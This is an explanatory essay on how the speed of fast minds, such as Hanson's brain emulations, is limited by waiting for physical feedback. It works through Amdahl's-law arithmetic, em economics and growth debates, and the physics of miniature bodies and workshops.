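# Fast minds in a slow world: projects that must wait for physical feedback

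## Fast minds and the time they spend waiting

A fast mind is one that thinks many times faster than a human. The usual example is a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that brain would (the economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em"). Nobody has built one. Subjective time is time as the mind experiences it, and calendar time is the time that passes for everyone else. The speed ratio, k, is the amount of subjective time the mind experiences per unit of calendar time. A mind with k = 1,000 experiences a thousand years in one calendar year.

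| Calendar time | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 7 days | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 1.1 years | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 27 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 week | 19 years | 190 years | 19,000 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

Estimates of how large k might become start from the speed of computer hardware. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, supposes that a digital brain needs a thousand sequential transistor operations for every neuron spike, and concludes that it would still think 10,000 times faster than a human. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* reaches a million, assuming that brain-like circuits could compute a thought in about a thousand clock cycles. Neither figure comes from a working emulation.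 The value of k could also change over time, because people can speed up a digital computer, slow it down or halt it for as long as they like, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this kind of mind its best-known name, speed superintelligence, in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes at length a passage in which Bostrom imagines an emulation that runs at 10,000 times human speed, reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend drops a teacup, the emulation running at 10,000 times human speed sees the cup sink toward the carpet over several hours, and has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is a slight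 overestimate, because a cup that falls one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter at that speed.

If a courier brings the replacement cup the next day, the mind has waited 27 years for it. A thesis that needs only books and thought takes an afternoon, or about five subjective years. If the thesis also needs one fourteen-hour overnight measurement, the mind spends another sixteen years waiting for the result. The rest of the subject follows from this difference between purely mental work, whose next step never depends on the outside world, and work that needs physical feedback. Physical feedback is information that a project can get only by acting on the world, or observing it, and waiting for the result.

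### Speeding up the mind and leaving the world alone

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, explains why the ratio of a mind's speed to that of its surroundings matters more than either speed alone. If both speed up together, nothing changes for the mind unless it can see an outside clock. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind gets more information for each decision, as an office worker would if very slow colleagues began to answer promptly. If only the mind speeds up, it has longer to reflect on each observation but fewer observations to reflect on. Hutter expects the extra reflection to improve decisions, but suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

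*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, suggests that a speed superintelligence might partly cope with a slow world by being very tiny or virtual. A virtual desk, library or workshop can run at the same speed as the mind that uses it. *The Temporal Singularity* (2018) argues that the outside world would hold back an accelerated agent even at moderate speeds, so the agent may need a simulated environment. It also argues that whole simulated civilisations could live through millions of years in a short stretch of calendar time, perhaps answering every question humans may ever ask.

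A simulation yields only the consequences of the rules that somebody wrote into it. Hutter gives the discovery of new physics as an example of what becomes harder or impossible in a virtual world, and observes that inhabitants who knew the program underneath it would have no fundamental physics left to find there. The same limit applies to more practical questions. A researcher can use a simulated liver to learn whether a drug harms real livers only as far as measurements on real livers have shown the simulation to be accurate, and somebody has to wait for those measurements.

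All this would be a nuisance for a mind that expected to live seventy subjective years. But a mind that ran for a calendar decade at k = 1,000 would live ten thousand subjective years, and the speed of the outside world would determine much of what those years could contain. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, an outline of a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, points out that digital minds need not get bored as humans do, and that faster processing could give them more well-being per unit of time than humans have. But an emulation copies a human brain, so it would presumably get bored too unless somebody edited that out. It would need a very large supply of projects, including some that gave it what Bernard Williams called categorical desires, which give a person reason to go on living.

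### The arithmetic of waiting

Projects that depend on physical feedback move in rounds, each a cycle of thinking, acting, waiting and learning the result. A round's latency, L, is the calendar time between starting an experiment or action and learning the result. Its width is the number of experiments run at the same time in that round. T is the number of subjective days of thought each round needs.

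Suppose a researcher needs ten weeks to interpret one result and design the next experiment, and each experiment takes a week. Then, in days, T = 70 and L = 7. At ordinary human speed, a round takes 77 days, 70 of them spent thinking. At k = 1,000, the thinking takes only 0.07 calendar days, or about an hour and forty minutes. The experiment still takes a week, which the mind experiences as 7,000 days.

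In general, a wait of L calendar days lasts kL subjective days, so a full round lasts T + kL subjective days, and a mind with only one project spends this share of its time thinking about it:

**share of time thinking = T / (T + kL)**

With the numbers above that is 70 out of 7,070 days, or 1%. On the calendar, T subjective days of thought take T/k days, so a project of R rounds takes:

**calendar days = R(L + T/k)**

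As k grows, T/k shrinks toward nothing and RL remains. The human researcher needs R(L + T) days, so even unlimited speed shortens the project at most (L + T)/L times, which is 1 + T/L. Here the limit is 11. Finally, while one project waits for kL subjective days, the mind can fit in kL/T spells of thought of length T on other projects. To stay busy it therefore needs, counting the project that is waiting:

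**projects in rotation, N = 1 + kL/T**

That makes 101. The example looks like this at other speeds:

| k | Calendar days per round | Times faster than a human | Share of time thinking on one project | Projects needed to stay busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 1 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 14 | 5.5 | 50% | 2 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 10 | 9% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 7.07 | 10.9 | 1% | 101 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.00007 | 11.0 | 0.001% | 100,001 |

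A mind ten times faster than a human gets half of the possible elevenfold speed-up, and a mind a hundred times faster gets nearly all of it. People disagree over whether hardware would allow a k of ten thousand or a million, but the difference would change how soon this project ends by only about a tenth of one percent. Cutting the latency from seven days to three and a half would raise the limit on the speed-up from 11 to 21.

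Computer engineers call this bound Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) argued against the view that future computers should consist of many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions in production runs went on managing data, and the computer apparently had to carry these out in sequence. Amdahl thought that a special-purpose machine might halve this share but would hardly cut it to a third, so total speed could rise at most five to seven times, however many processors shared the remaining work. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give a simple illustration. If a program spends 75% of its time in one function, making that function infinitely fast makes the whole program at most four times faster. A project with three days of thought for every day of waiting has the same limit, because instant thought would cut every four days to one.

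The bound assumes a fixed project, but a fast mind could change the project. Instead of 70 days, it could spend the whole of each wait, 19 subjective years, going over what it already knew, and might then need fewer rounds. How much this would save depends on how much a mind can learn by thinking for longer about a little evidence. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, gives reasons for caution. People who practise without feedback may keep repeating the same mistakes, and in some entire professions, such as clinical psychology and parole work, experience does little to improve performance, partly because the work gives so little usable feedback. Weather forecasting is limited for a different reason, which is that small errors in the first measurements grow as the forecast reaches further ahead, and more thought cannot remove them. Sotala adds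 that although prediction has limits, humans are not necessarily near them. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) is more sceptical about speed and doubts that it is the main constraint on good ideas, but makes the remark in passing and without evidence.

Running more tests at once can also reduce R. Suppose one of 1,024 samples is contaminated, and a week-long test can show whether a batch contains it. A researcher who tests half of the remaining samples each time finds the contaminated one in ten weeks. A researcher who numbers the samples from 0 to 1,023 in binary can find it in one week by running ten tests at once, one for each digit. Each batch contains every sample with a 1 in that digit, so the positive and negative results give the contaminated sample's number. Not every project allows this. A plant breeder who crosses the best plants of each generation cannot begin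 the second generation until the first has flowered, no matter how many greenhouses are available.

At any moment, 100 of the 101 projects have an experiment in progress, so somebody has to supply 100 sets of apparatus to keep one mind occupied. The mind also returns to each project after 19 subjective years away, by which time a human researcher would have forgotten most of it. If each project takes ten rounds, the mind finishes more than 500 of them in a calendar year and needs as many new ones.

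Pausing avoids most of these problems. A mind with a single project could halt during every wait and resume when the result came in, with its memory fresh and no boredom. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* also describes emulations that restart from a saved state, and a separate copy could look after each project in this way. But if our researcher at k = 1,000 halted through each week-long experiment, it would live about ten subjective years per calendar year instead of a thousand. The project would finish no later, but the researcher would lose most of the very long life that made the supply of projects a problem.

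### Measuring, making and other people

So far L has been a single number, but the calendar days it counts have different causes. Some are spent on measurement, waiting for a culture to grow, a patient to recover or relapse, or a planet to move far enough along its orbit for an astronomer to notice. How long this takes depends on the process under study, although a cleverer experimenter can sometimes get the answer sooner from a fainter signal.

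Other days are spent making the apparatus, the materials or the product itself. Even in Hutter's account of runaway progress, physical machines in factories make the new computers that fast minds would run on. More machines can shorten this delay, and so can smaller machines if the item they are making is also small.

Fast minds must also wait for other people. At k = 1,000, a colleague who thinks for ten seconds before replying keeps the mind waiting for almost three subjective hours. At k = 1,000,000, according to *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, watching somebody walk to work would be like watching grass grow. Hutter supposes that fast minds might talk to ordinary humans in slow motion, passing on information only as fast as the human brain can absorb it. *Superintelligence 5* notes that companies, governments and academic fields seem to move more slowly than the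 individuals in them. Extra apparatus would not shorten the wait for a committee that meets once a month.

A single project can run into all of these delays in turn, and the longest one then mostly determines how long the project takes. Suppose an astronomer needs a year to persuade a funding body, five years to build a new instrument, and a month to observe. Removing the month of observation would shorten the project by little more than one percent, even though at k = 1,000 that month lasts 82 subjective years and the astronomer would naturally want to work hard on shortening it.

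## Hanson's brain emulations: which jobs reward speed

Since the early 1990s, Robin Hanson has been working out how fast minds would earn a living. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) sketched an economy of "uploads", an older word for ems, and *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016; revised 2018) expanded the sketch into a book. In the book, Hanson assumes that anyone can copy an em cheaply and that firms compete with little regulation, so wages fall close to the cost of the hardware an em runs on. Ems that poor can't afford speed they have no use for, so predicting which ems run fast also means predicting which jobs let a mind use its speed.

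### What speed costs

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. An em at 1,000 times human speed costs 1,000 times as much per calendar day as one at human speed, but it also gets 1,000 times as many subjective days, so each subjective day costs the same. If a job consists only of thinking, a fast em finishes it sooner for the same money.

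Waiting makes speed expensive. If an em did the job of the researcher with the week-long experiments and kept running through the waits, somebody would have to pay for 77 subjective days per round at human speed, 140 at k = 10 and 7,070 at k = 1,000. Going from human speed to k = 10 saves nine calendar weeks per round and less than doubles the price. Going from k = 10 to k = 1,000 saves about one more week and multiplies the price by about fifty.

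The em could avoid most of this cost by pausing or slowing down, since in Hanson's scenario ems can change speed by moving to other hardware. In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) imagines an em that speeds up for its day off and is back at work two minutes later, fully rested. Retired ems would instead slow down to a thousandth of their working speed, where they would cost very little to keep and would see the outside world race past.

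### Why a thousand

Hanson calls an em with k = 1,000 a kilo-em and expects this to be the typical speed. Future Thinkers' *FTP030*, a podcast interview, has the clearest explanation. An em wants to learn a trade once and practise it for a career of perhaps a subjective century or more, before its mind becomes too inflexible to compete with younger ones. Hanson assumes that jobs change about as fast as the economy doubles, and that an em economy would double every month. To fit a hundred-year career into that month, an em must run about 1,200 times as fast as a human.

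The speed of light discourages ems from going much faster. People take about a tenth of a second to react, so they hardly notice a shorter delay in a conversation. A kilo-em reacts a thousand times faster, in a ten-thousandth of a second, and in that time light travels 30 kilometres. A remark has to reach the other em and the answer has to come back, so the two can be at most 15 kilometres apart. For any speed ratio:

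**greatest distance = (speed of light × 0.1 seconds) / 2k = 15,000 km / k**

At human speed this covers most of the Earth. The formula also reproduces the other distances in the 2012 talk, which are roughly 1,000 kilometres at 16 times human speed, 60 kilometres at 256 times and one metre at 16 million times. In the podcast Hanson gives 40 kilometres for kilo-ems, which is too far even for a one-way signal, so the book's figure of 15 kilometres is better. Even that is a little high, because light in glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in empty space, which reduces the distance to 10 kilometres before counting any delay from switching equipment.

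Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few very large, dense cities. A kilo-em could talk naturally with people across a large part of such a city. An em ten times faster could do so only within a kilometre and a half, so it would need to be near its colleagues, probably on expensive land in the centre.

The lower limit on k depends entirely on the growth forecast. If the economy doubled less often, a century-long career would fit into one doubling at a much lower speed:

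| Growth of the economy | Time to double | k needed to fit a 100-year career |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as today | 15 years | 7 |
| Twice as fast | 7.5 years | 13 |
| Ten times as fast | 1.5 years | 67 |
| Hanson's em economy | 1 month | 1,200 |

So the argument for k = 1,000 as the usual speed is no stronger than the argument for monthly doubling. The light-speed limit applies either way, but it is only a reason to avoid speeds above about a thousand, not a reason to run that fast.

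### Managers, programmers and plumbers

Within an em city, speeds would vary with the job. In another interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says that, as a general rule, most ems would run near the speed of whatever or whoever they deal with. An em running a small, quick system such as a nano-factory must be fast, while one steering a supertanker can be slow because the ship takes a long time to turn. Physical work can therefore reward speed if the machinery, or the em's own body, is small enough to keep up.

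Managers deal mostly with other minds. Hanson describes a firm of 341 people in which every four workers have a boss, every four bosses have a boss, and so on up to a single chief. The 256 workers and 64 line bosses need 21 people above them, who spend most of their time in meetings. One em running at 21 times human speed could replace all 21, which would eliminate the meetings among them. Its subordinates would speed up briefly whenever it needed to talk to them.

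Readers of this example have asked why the firm would leave its workers at human speed. Sixteen workers, four line bosses and a chief, all running 16 times faster than humans, could do the same work in the same time. This smaller firm would need almost exactly as much computing, but it would store only 21 minds instead of 321 and would presumably be easier to manage. Hanson replied that fast ems need expensive locations close to one another, that each task involves talking to particular people, and that most tasks have a deadline, with little reward for finishing much sooner. Another reader suggested that the workers might have 256 different skills, for example if each translated a text into a different language.

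The objection looks right for purely mental work that needs only one skill, and the smaller team would probably win there. But a worker who spends most of the day waiting for a customer or a machine gains little from running 16 times faster, unless the firm can give that worker 16 customers or machines to look after in turn.

Programmers also run fast in Hanson's account. If two groups raced to finish a piece of software, both would run at the highest speed available, and the race would be over almost at once. Programmers would still do some waiting because, as Hanson pointed out in 1994, computers would seem slower to a fast upload and so be less useful. A test that takes a calendar minute would last 17 subjective hours for a kilo-em. In the book, Hanson expects this to push ems toward software that splits its work among many processors, because no single device can keep speeding up along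 with the minds that use it. Some very fast developers might still spend a lifetime on one system.

Hanson expects most ems to work in virtual offices. In the podcast, he reasons that most jobs today are desk jobs, so most em jobs probably would be too, and that a virtual desk costs less than a real one. In the 2012 talk, he estimated that "maybe 20 percent" of ems would do physical work, a figure others have repeated. He offers no calculation for it there, and it seems to be a guess by analogy with present-day jobs. It is also a poor guide to how much ems would wait for physical feedback, because a desk job can depend on physical work. An engineer at a virtual desk may design a pump in an afternoon and then wait weeks for somebody to build and test it.

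Hanson had already noted this difficulty in 1994. An upload could relax in any virtual world it liked, but a virtual world for real work would have to reflect the physical, software, knowledge or social world the work concerned. The temperature readings in a chemical plant's virtual control room would therefore rise only as fast as the temperature in the plant.

In the same paper, Hanson suggested writing novels and doing mathematics as trades for the first uploads, because an upload with very crude fingers and eyes or ears could manage them. Both trades also need very little physical feedback. In most other trades, early uploads might find that extra speed was not worth the cost of faster hardware. They could get through the reading for a new job quickly, but people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues. At first, most of those colleagues would be human, and most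 of the physical processes the uploads managed would be tuned to human speeds. Hanson expected this to change as uploads became common enough for whole communities to settle on a faster pace.

Deliveries would be harder to speed up, because goods can't be sent as data the way ems can. If a van needs half an hour to cross a city, a kilo-em waits three subjective weeks for the parcel. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* gives the example of a one-hour hypersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles, which would take forty subjective days. Hanson therefore expects ems to make most things close to where they need them and to have very little interest in space travel.

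### Speed and economic growth

Hanson argues that the speed of ems should not add much to economic growth. He lists among the myths about growth the idea that if ems think a thousand times faster than humans, their economy would grow a thousand times faster too. Speed adds little partly because the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed. A thousand kilo-ems (ems running at a thousand times human speed) cost as much to run as a million ems at human speed and do the same amount of thinking per calendar day, so for the economy as a whole, buying speed is mainly another way of buying labour.

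In Hanson's view, the em economy grows quickly mostly because factories can make workers as fast as they make everything else. Today firms can build machines in weeks, but people take decades to grow up and train, and extra machines soon stop being useful without extra people. Once a factory can produce the hardware for another em, labour and machinery can double together. How fast they double depends on how fast the factories can reproduce themselves.

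Alexander's *Book Review* quotes the book's main estimate that machine shops and factories today take roughly one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, quality and value to the ones they contain. Hanson also uses 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times longer, in about five weeks. A second estimate comes from history. The economy doubled about every quarter of a million years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks on these rounded figures, or between a week and a month by the book's own estimate. Hanson settles on a doubling time of one month.

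Faster managers would not make a factory copy itself sooner if its machines were already running at full speed. They might design a factory that copied itself faster, and Hanson thinks further innovation could cut the doubling time to a week or even a day. But somebody would have to build and test each new design, so this progress also depends on physical feedback.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reach a similar view of what matters through a different argument. They ask whether AI automation could speed up economic growth about tenfold and identify three main reasons why it might: people can scale up an AI workforce in a way they cannot scale up a human one, it can expand rapidly, and a burst of automation can greatly increase output in a short time. None of these requires any individual AI to think faster than a human.

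The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, rejected the growth forecast in a review for Econlib (2016), calling it the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks slow real economies, including planning rules, natural resources and suitable locations. He added that if ems turned out to be bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their own slow pace. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate, and in a shorter Econlib (2016) post he predicted that the world economy would never double within a year. *Hanson's Predictions*, in which Caplan went through five random pages of the book, allows "a few extra percentage-points of growth per year" and agrees that more productive teams of ems could quickly displace weaker ones.

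Hanson replied, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, that somebody could have made the same argument before farming or before industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, and people eventually overcame them. A city or nation that removed the remaining obstacles to em growth might quickly dominate the world, so at least one would have a strong reason to try. *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson's later summary of the dispute, adds that growth rates have twice jumped more than fiftyfold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked in a comment on Caplan's shorter post which bottleneck could not double within a year at any level of technology.

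These replies make it hard to rule out another acceleration in growth, but they are weaker support for monthly doubling. Cutting the doubling time from fifteen years to one month is a 180-fold acceleration. If we treat a doubling very roughly as a project and apply Amdahl's law, tasks that stay at their present pace can account for at most 1/180 of the current doubling time, or about half a percent. A few planning hearings, mines and safety tests could easily take that long. Caplan's remark about humans filling the gaps is therefore a serious objection to the size of Hanson's estimate, though Caplan's near-certainty that growth will barely change is less well supported. With a more modest acceleration, ems would also have less reason to run at k = 1,000.

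### A research boom in a tenth of a second

Speed might transform research even if it adds little to growth in general. Some of Hanson's critics argued that ems would invent human-level AI almost as soon as they appeared, ending the age of em within hours. In the most extreme version of the calculation, about a thousand researchers of average quality now work on AI and would need three centuries to reach human level. An em economy could employ a million researchers, each a hundred times better than average and running a million times faster than a human. Research would then go a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of it would take a tenth of a second.

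Hanson answered in 2016 with several objections. A million ems at a million times human speed cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. Researchers who are a hundred times more productive than their colleagues have partly been lucky in their topics, and their copies would not all do as well on new ones. Most innovation does not come from formal research. Where people have measured it, progress seems to grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.

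The square root weakens the critics' claim less than one might expect. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that rate three centuries of research take a little over eight hours. If we also drop the assumption that every em is a hundred times better than average, they take three and a half days. The measurements also concern larger numbers of researchers, who can duplicate one another's work, whereas one researcher who thinks faster can build each idea on the last. The square root may therefore underestimate how much speed helps purely mental work. Hanson's point about cost is stronger, but it implies only that the boom must wait until the economy is large enough.

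Waiting for physical feedback could stretch three days into years. Hanson also argues that the same large workforce of fast researchers could speed up any field that physical processes do not strongly limit. Fields that depend moderately on physical processes could spend more to compensate and would slow down only a little. AI research would then gain only a modest lead, because nearly all other fields would be accelerating too.

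Hanson gives no measurements of how far money can compensate. Suppose the researchers in a field spend a tenth of their time waiting for physical results, and then become kilo-ems, which think a thousand times faster than humans. If each project still needs all of its experiments, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to about tenfold. Economists often use the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which more of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. If thought has a weight of 0.9 in that formula and experiments have a weight of 0.1, a thousandfold increase in thought speeds up progress by 1,000 to the power of 0.9, or about 500 times. A purely mental field would speed up a thousand times, so the field that needs experiments would lag behind it by a factor of about a hundred under the first assumption and about two under the second.

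Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement about AI and growth to the same issue. Many economists expect small effects because they treat production bottlenecks, which they call weak links, as serious constraints. How much such bottlenecks limit research probably varies by field. Extra thought can replace some experiments, but a chemist cannot always determine whether a compound is toxic by reasoning alone.

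Spending more on the experiments themselves can also save time, but it soon becomes very expensive. Suppose each experiment has two possible results, and the result determines the next experiment. A laboratory could run both possible follow-ups at the same time as the first experiment, and so finish two rounds in the time of one, with three experiments instead of two. Finishing ten rounds in that time would take 1,023 experiments instead of ten. Twenty rounds would take more than a million, and a hundred rounds about 10³⁰.

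So in the field that spends a tenth of its time waiting, a laboratory might pay a hundred times more per round, shorten its waits tenfold, and progress about ninety times faster than it did with human researchers. A purely mental field would still progress eleven times faster than that laboratory. The price would be lower if the experiments did not depend on one another's results, as in the search for the contaminated sample. The plant breeder could not get a faster result by spending more.

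Hanson's claim therefore holds for fields where researchers can replace experiments with thought or run them in any order, but it fails for many others. If those other fields are common, fast minds would advance knowledge unevenly. Software and mathematics would advance much faster than medicine and materials, and AI research would fall in between because training a new system also takes time.

### The forecast that failed

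All of this assumes that ems arrive before anyone builds human-level AI by other means, as Hanson expected. He explained in the io9 interview that he had asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come in the previous twenty years, and they typically answered five to ten percent of the way to human abilities. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Hanson thought ems might take only about one century, and he predicted in the book that AI would be less than halfway to human level when they appeared.

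Alexander's *Book Review* objected that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within fifty years, in favour of informal conversations. Alexander added that Hanson had accepted a few futurists' hopes about brain scanning without asking neuroscientists for a similar estimate. He also argued that engineers usually build a technology before they understand its biological counterpart, as they did when they made cars without copying muscles and aeroplanes without copying flapping wings. When the writer Calum Chace called Hanson's position dogmatic, Hanson replied in *Chace on Age of Em* that expecting ems first was no more dogmatic than expecting AI first. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson claimed less expertise on the likelihood of the em scenario than on its consequences.

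Alexander was right about the order of events. AI has advanced far faster than Hanson forecast, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson was also slow to shorten his timetable for the economy. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expected the next great acceleration of growth "sometime in the next few centuries".

The failed forecast was about how people would build fast minds, and the argument about physical rates does not depend on that. An AI system not copied from a brain has to wait just as long for a factory, a delivery or a signal from across a city. Hanson's reasoning about careers, however, relies on a human brain that takes years to train and eventually becomes inflexible. If developers can retrain an AI system whenever its job changes, it does not need to fit a century of work into one doubling of the economy, so Hanson's main reason for expecting a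 thousand times human speed does not apply.

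## Craft with miniature hands: which physical processes speed up at small scale

Most of Hanson's ems work at virtual desks, but those that do physical work need hands that can keep up with their minds. In 1994, Hanson proposed giving fast uploads proportionally smaller bodies. An upload running about 260 times faster than a human would have a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, with its brain inside its head, and use about 16 watts. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives a kilo-em a body about a millimetre tall. Scaling down a 1.8-metre person in strict proportion would give a height of 1.8 millimetres.

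A cabinetmaker of that size might saw, plane and chisel at its own speed. But furniture also requires trees to grow, wood to dry and glue to harden, and shrinking the workshop affects each differently.

### Why small limbs move quickly

Suppose an engineer makes an arm half as long, with the same shape and materials. A muscle pulls in proportion to its cross-section, so the force falls to a quarter. The force also acts on a lever half as long, so the turning effect falls to an eighth. But the arm has only an eighth of the mass, and that mass is half as far from the joint, so the arm is 32 times easier to turn. It picks up speed four times as quickly and swings through the same angle in half the time. Meyer-Vernet and Rospars (2015), in *How fast do living organisms move*, also derive that a limb's swing time is proportional to its length.

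A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that it might be more practical to speed up a normal-sized body. A reply, apparently from Hanson, called the relation between speed and size "simple, general, and based on very basic physics". The arithmetic supports this, since a full-size hand that normally moves at one metre per second would have to move at a kilometre per second to keep up with a kilo-em. That is about three times the speed of sound, and a steel arm swinging that fast would pull itself apart. A miniature hand covers a thousandth of the distance in a thousandth of the time, so it still moves at one metre per second.

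Real animals fall well short of the rule because their muscles can't supply enough power. Meyer-Vernet and Rospars estimate that a full-strength stroke uses about 200 joules per kilogram of muscle in an animal of any size, and that muscle can supply at most about 2,000 watts per kilogram, which allows ten strokes a second. Nearly all runners and swimmers, from bacteria to whales, have a top speed of about ten body lengths per second, give or take a factor of ten. Usain Bolt reached six, and a 4-millimetre ant reaches 15. A kilo-em would need to move at about 800 body lengths per second to feel that it was walking at a leisurely pace.

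Small robots are no quicker. The World Economic Forum's *How a 3D micro-robot the size of an ant is the future* (2019) describes a two-millimetre robot that moves on vibrating bristles at four body lengths, or about eight millimetres, per second. According to Nautilus' *This Robot Is Tinier Than a Grain of Salt*, the engineer Marc Miskin calls it "incredibly difficult" to build independent robots smaller than a millimetre, a problem that had held up the field for 40 years.

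Featherwing beetles come much closer. In *Extraordinary flight performance of the smallest beetles*, Farisenkov, Lapina and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 species of beetle flying. The fastest featherwing, 0.9 millimetres long, reached 0.88 metres per second, or 975 body lengths per second, the highest relative horizontal speed on record for any animal. To a kilo-em, flying at that speed would feel like a slow walk. But the beetle's greatest acceleration was 14 metres per second per second, and at that rate a kilo-em would need more than a subjective minute to reach walking pace. The rule also implies that large and small beetles fly equally fast in metres per second, but a burying beetle 23 times as long as the featherwing flew 2.6 times as fast.

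Some small animals get around the power limit with springs. Quanta Magazine's *Too Small for Big Muscles, Tiny Animals Use Springs* (2018) gives fleas, ants and mantis shrimp as examples. The animal loads the spring slowly and releases it suddenly, which suits a jump or a hammer blow better than sawing, which takes repeated strokes. A kilo-em making one full-strength stroke per subjective second would need a hundred times more power per kilogram than muscle can supply. Its whole body would weigh less than a tenth of a milligram, so this comes to only about 14 milliwatts. A thin wire could carry that much, but nobody has built motors that could turn it into such fast and precise movement.

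### Weak gravity and strong glue

Gravity would seem a thousand times weaker to a kilo-em. A chisel that rolled off a bench 0.9 millimetres high would take 14 milliseconds to land, or 14 subjective seconds. The cabinetmaker could easily catch it, but boards might not stay still on the bench under their own weight.

Draughts would be more troublesome, because the push of a draught on a body shrinks with the square of the body's length, while weight shrinks with the cube. Relative to its weight, a kilo-em would feel a thousand times as much push as a human in the same draught. Surface tension increases even more relative to weight, because it depends only on the length of the wet edge. Water pulling along a one-millimetre edge exerts a force about a hundred times a kilo-em's weight. Small bodies are strong for their weight, so the cabinetmaker could probably pull free, but every brush and glue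 pot would need a new design.

The body would also have trouble getting rid of heat. Hanson's 7-millimetre upload would have to lose 16 watts through about 27 square millimetres of skin, about ten thousand times as much per unit of area as a resting human. If it could lose heat only by radiation, its surface would reach about 1,500°C. Hanson wrote that such uploads "would glow like Tinkerbell" in air, and suggested they might live underwater to keep cool.

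With the same hardware, the problem would be even worse for a kilo-em. Its brain would use nearly four times as much power, and its skin would have about a fifteenth of the area. More efficient computers would help, and so would keeping the brain elsewhere and operating the body by remote control, which Hanson also suggested in 1994. Even with the light-speed limit, the brain could be several kilometres from the workshop.

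### The kilo-em cabinetmaker

Suppose engineers solve these problems and a kilo-em sets up a workshop at a thousandth of the usual size. Whether it has to wait for a process depends on how the duration of that process changes with length. If the duration is proportional to the nth power of length, and everything shrinks by a factor of k, then:

**subjective time = time at human size × k¹⁻ⁿ**

| Process | n | At human size | At a thousandth of the size | As the kilo-em experiences it |
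|---|---|---|---|---|
| One saw stroke | 1 | 1 second | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| A chisel falling off the bench | ½ | 0.43 seconds | 14 milliseconds | 14 seconds |
| A board drying | 2 | 1 year | 32 seconds | 9 hours |
| Glue curing by chemical reaction | 0 | 1 day | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| An oak growing big enough to saw | 0 | 100 years | 100 years | 100,000 years |

Drying is quick at small scale because water moves through wood by diffusion. Its molecules wander at random, taking on average four times as long to get twice as far. Heat spreads through solids in the same way. In *The pitch drop experiment*, Edgeworth, Dalton and Parnell (1984) use this square law to estimate that a centimetre of pitch, a tarry solid, takes about 0.7 hours to adjust to a new temperature. A hundredth of a millimetre would take 2.5 milliseconds. If a kilo-em used hot glue, it would cool within a few subjective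 seconds, perhaps before the joint was together.

Woodworkers traditionally allow about a year of air-drying for each inch of thickness, although many kinds of wood need only a few months. Under the square law, a one-inch board shrunk to a thousandth of its size would be 25 micrometres thick and dry in about 32 seconds. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower because drying also depends on how quickly the air carries moisture away from the surface.

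Chemical reactions, by contrast, don't speed up at small scale. How fast a glue cures depends on its ingredients and temperature, so a small joint takes as long as a large one. The cabinetmaker could instead choose a glue that sets mainly by losing water. A joint that took a day to set at full size would then take about a minute and a half of subjective time. It could also heat the glue. Many reactions go roughly twice as fast for every 10°C, so an extra 60°C would cut a curing time of 2.7 subjective years to about 16 subjective days, if the glue and the wood could stand it. Some adhesives cure under ultraviolet light in about ten seconds, or a little under three subjective hours.

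Trees would still take a century to grow, but this would hardly delay the cabinetmaker, because one full-size board has the volume of a billion miniature ones.

The miniature boards would no longer be wood in any useful sense. The cells that make up most of a pine board are typically about 30 micrometres across and three or four millimetres long, so a miniature board would be thinner than a single cell, and one two millimetres long would also be shorter than a cell. In oak, the largest sap-carrying vessels are about 0.3 millimetres wide, so they would look like trenches 30 centimetres across to the cabinetmaker. A fine plane shaving would be about 50 nanometres thick, much thinner than a cell wall. The estimate of drying time also becomes less reliable, because the water would be leaving cells that the saw had already cut open.

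A kilo-em could presumably develop a craft around glass, metal or plastic, which are more uniform than wood at that scale. But a human cabinetmaker who became an em would have to learn the new materials almost from scratch, because much of the old skill was knowing how oak splits, bends and swells.

### Full-size furniture

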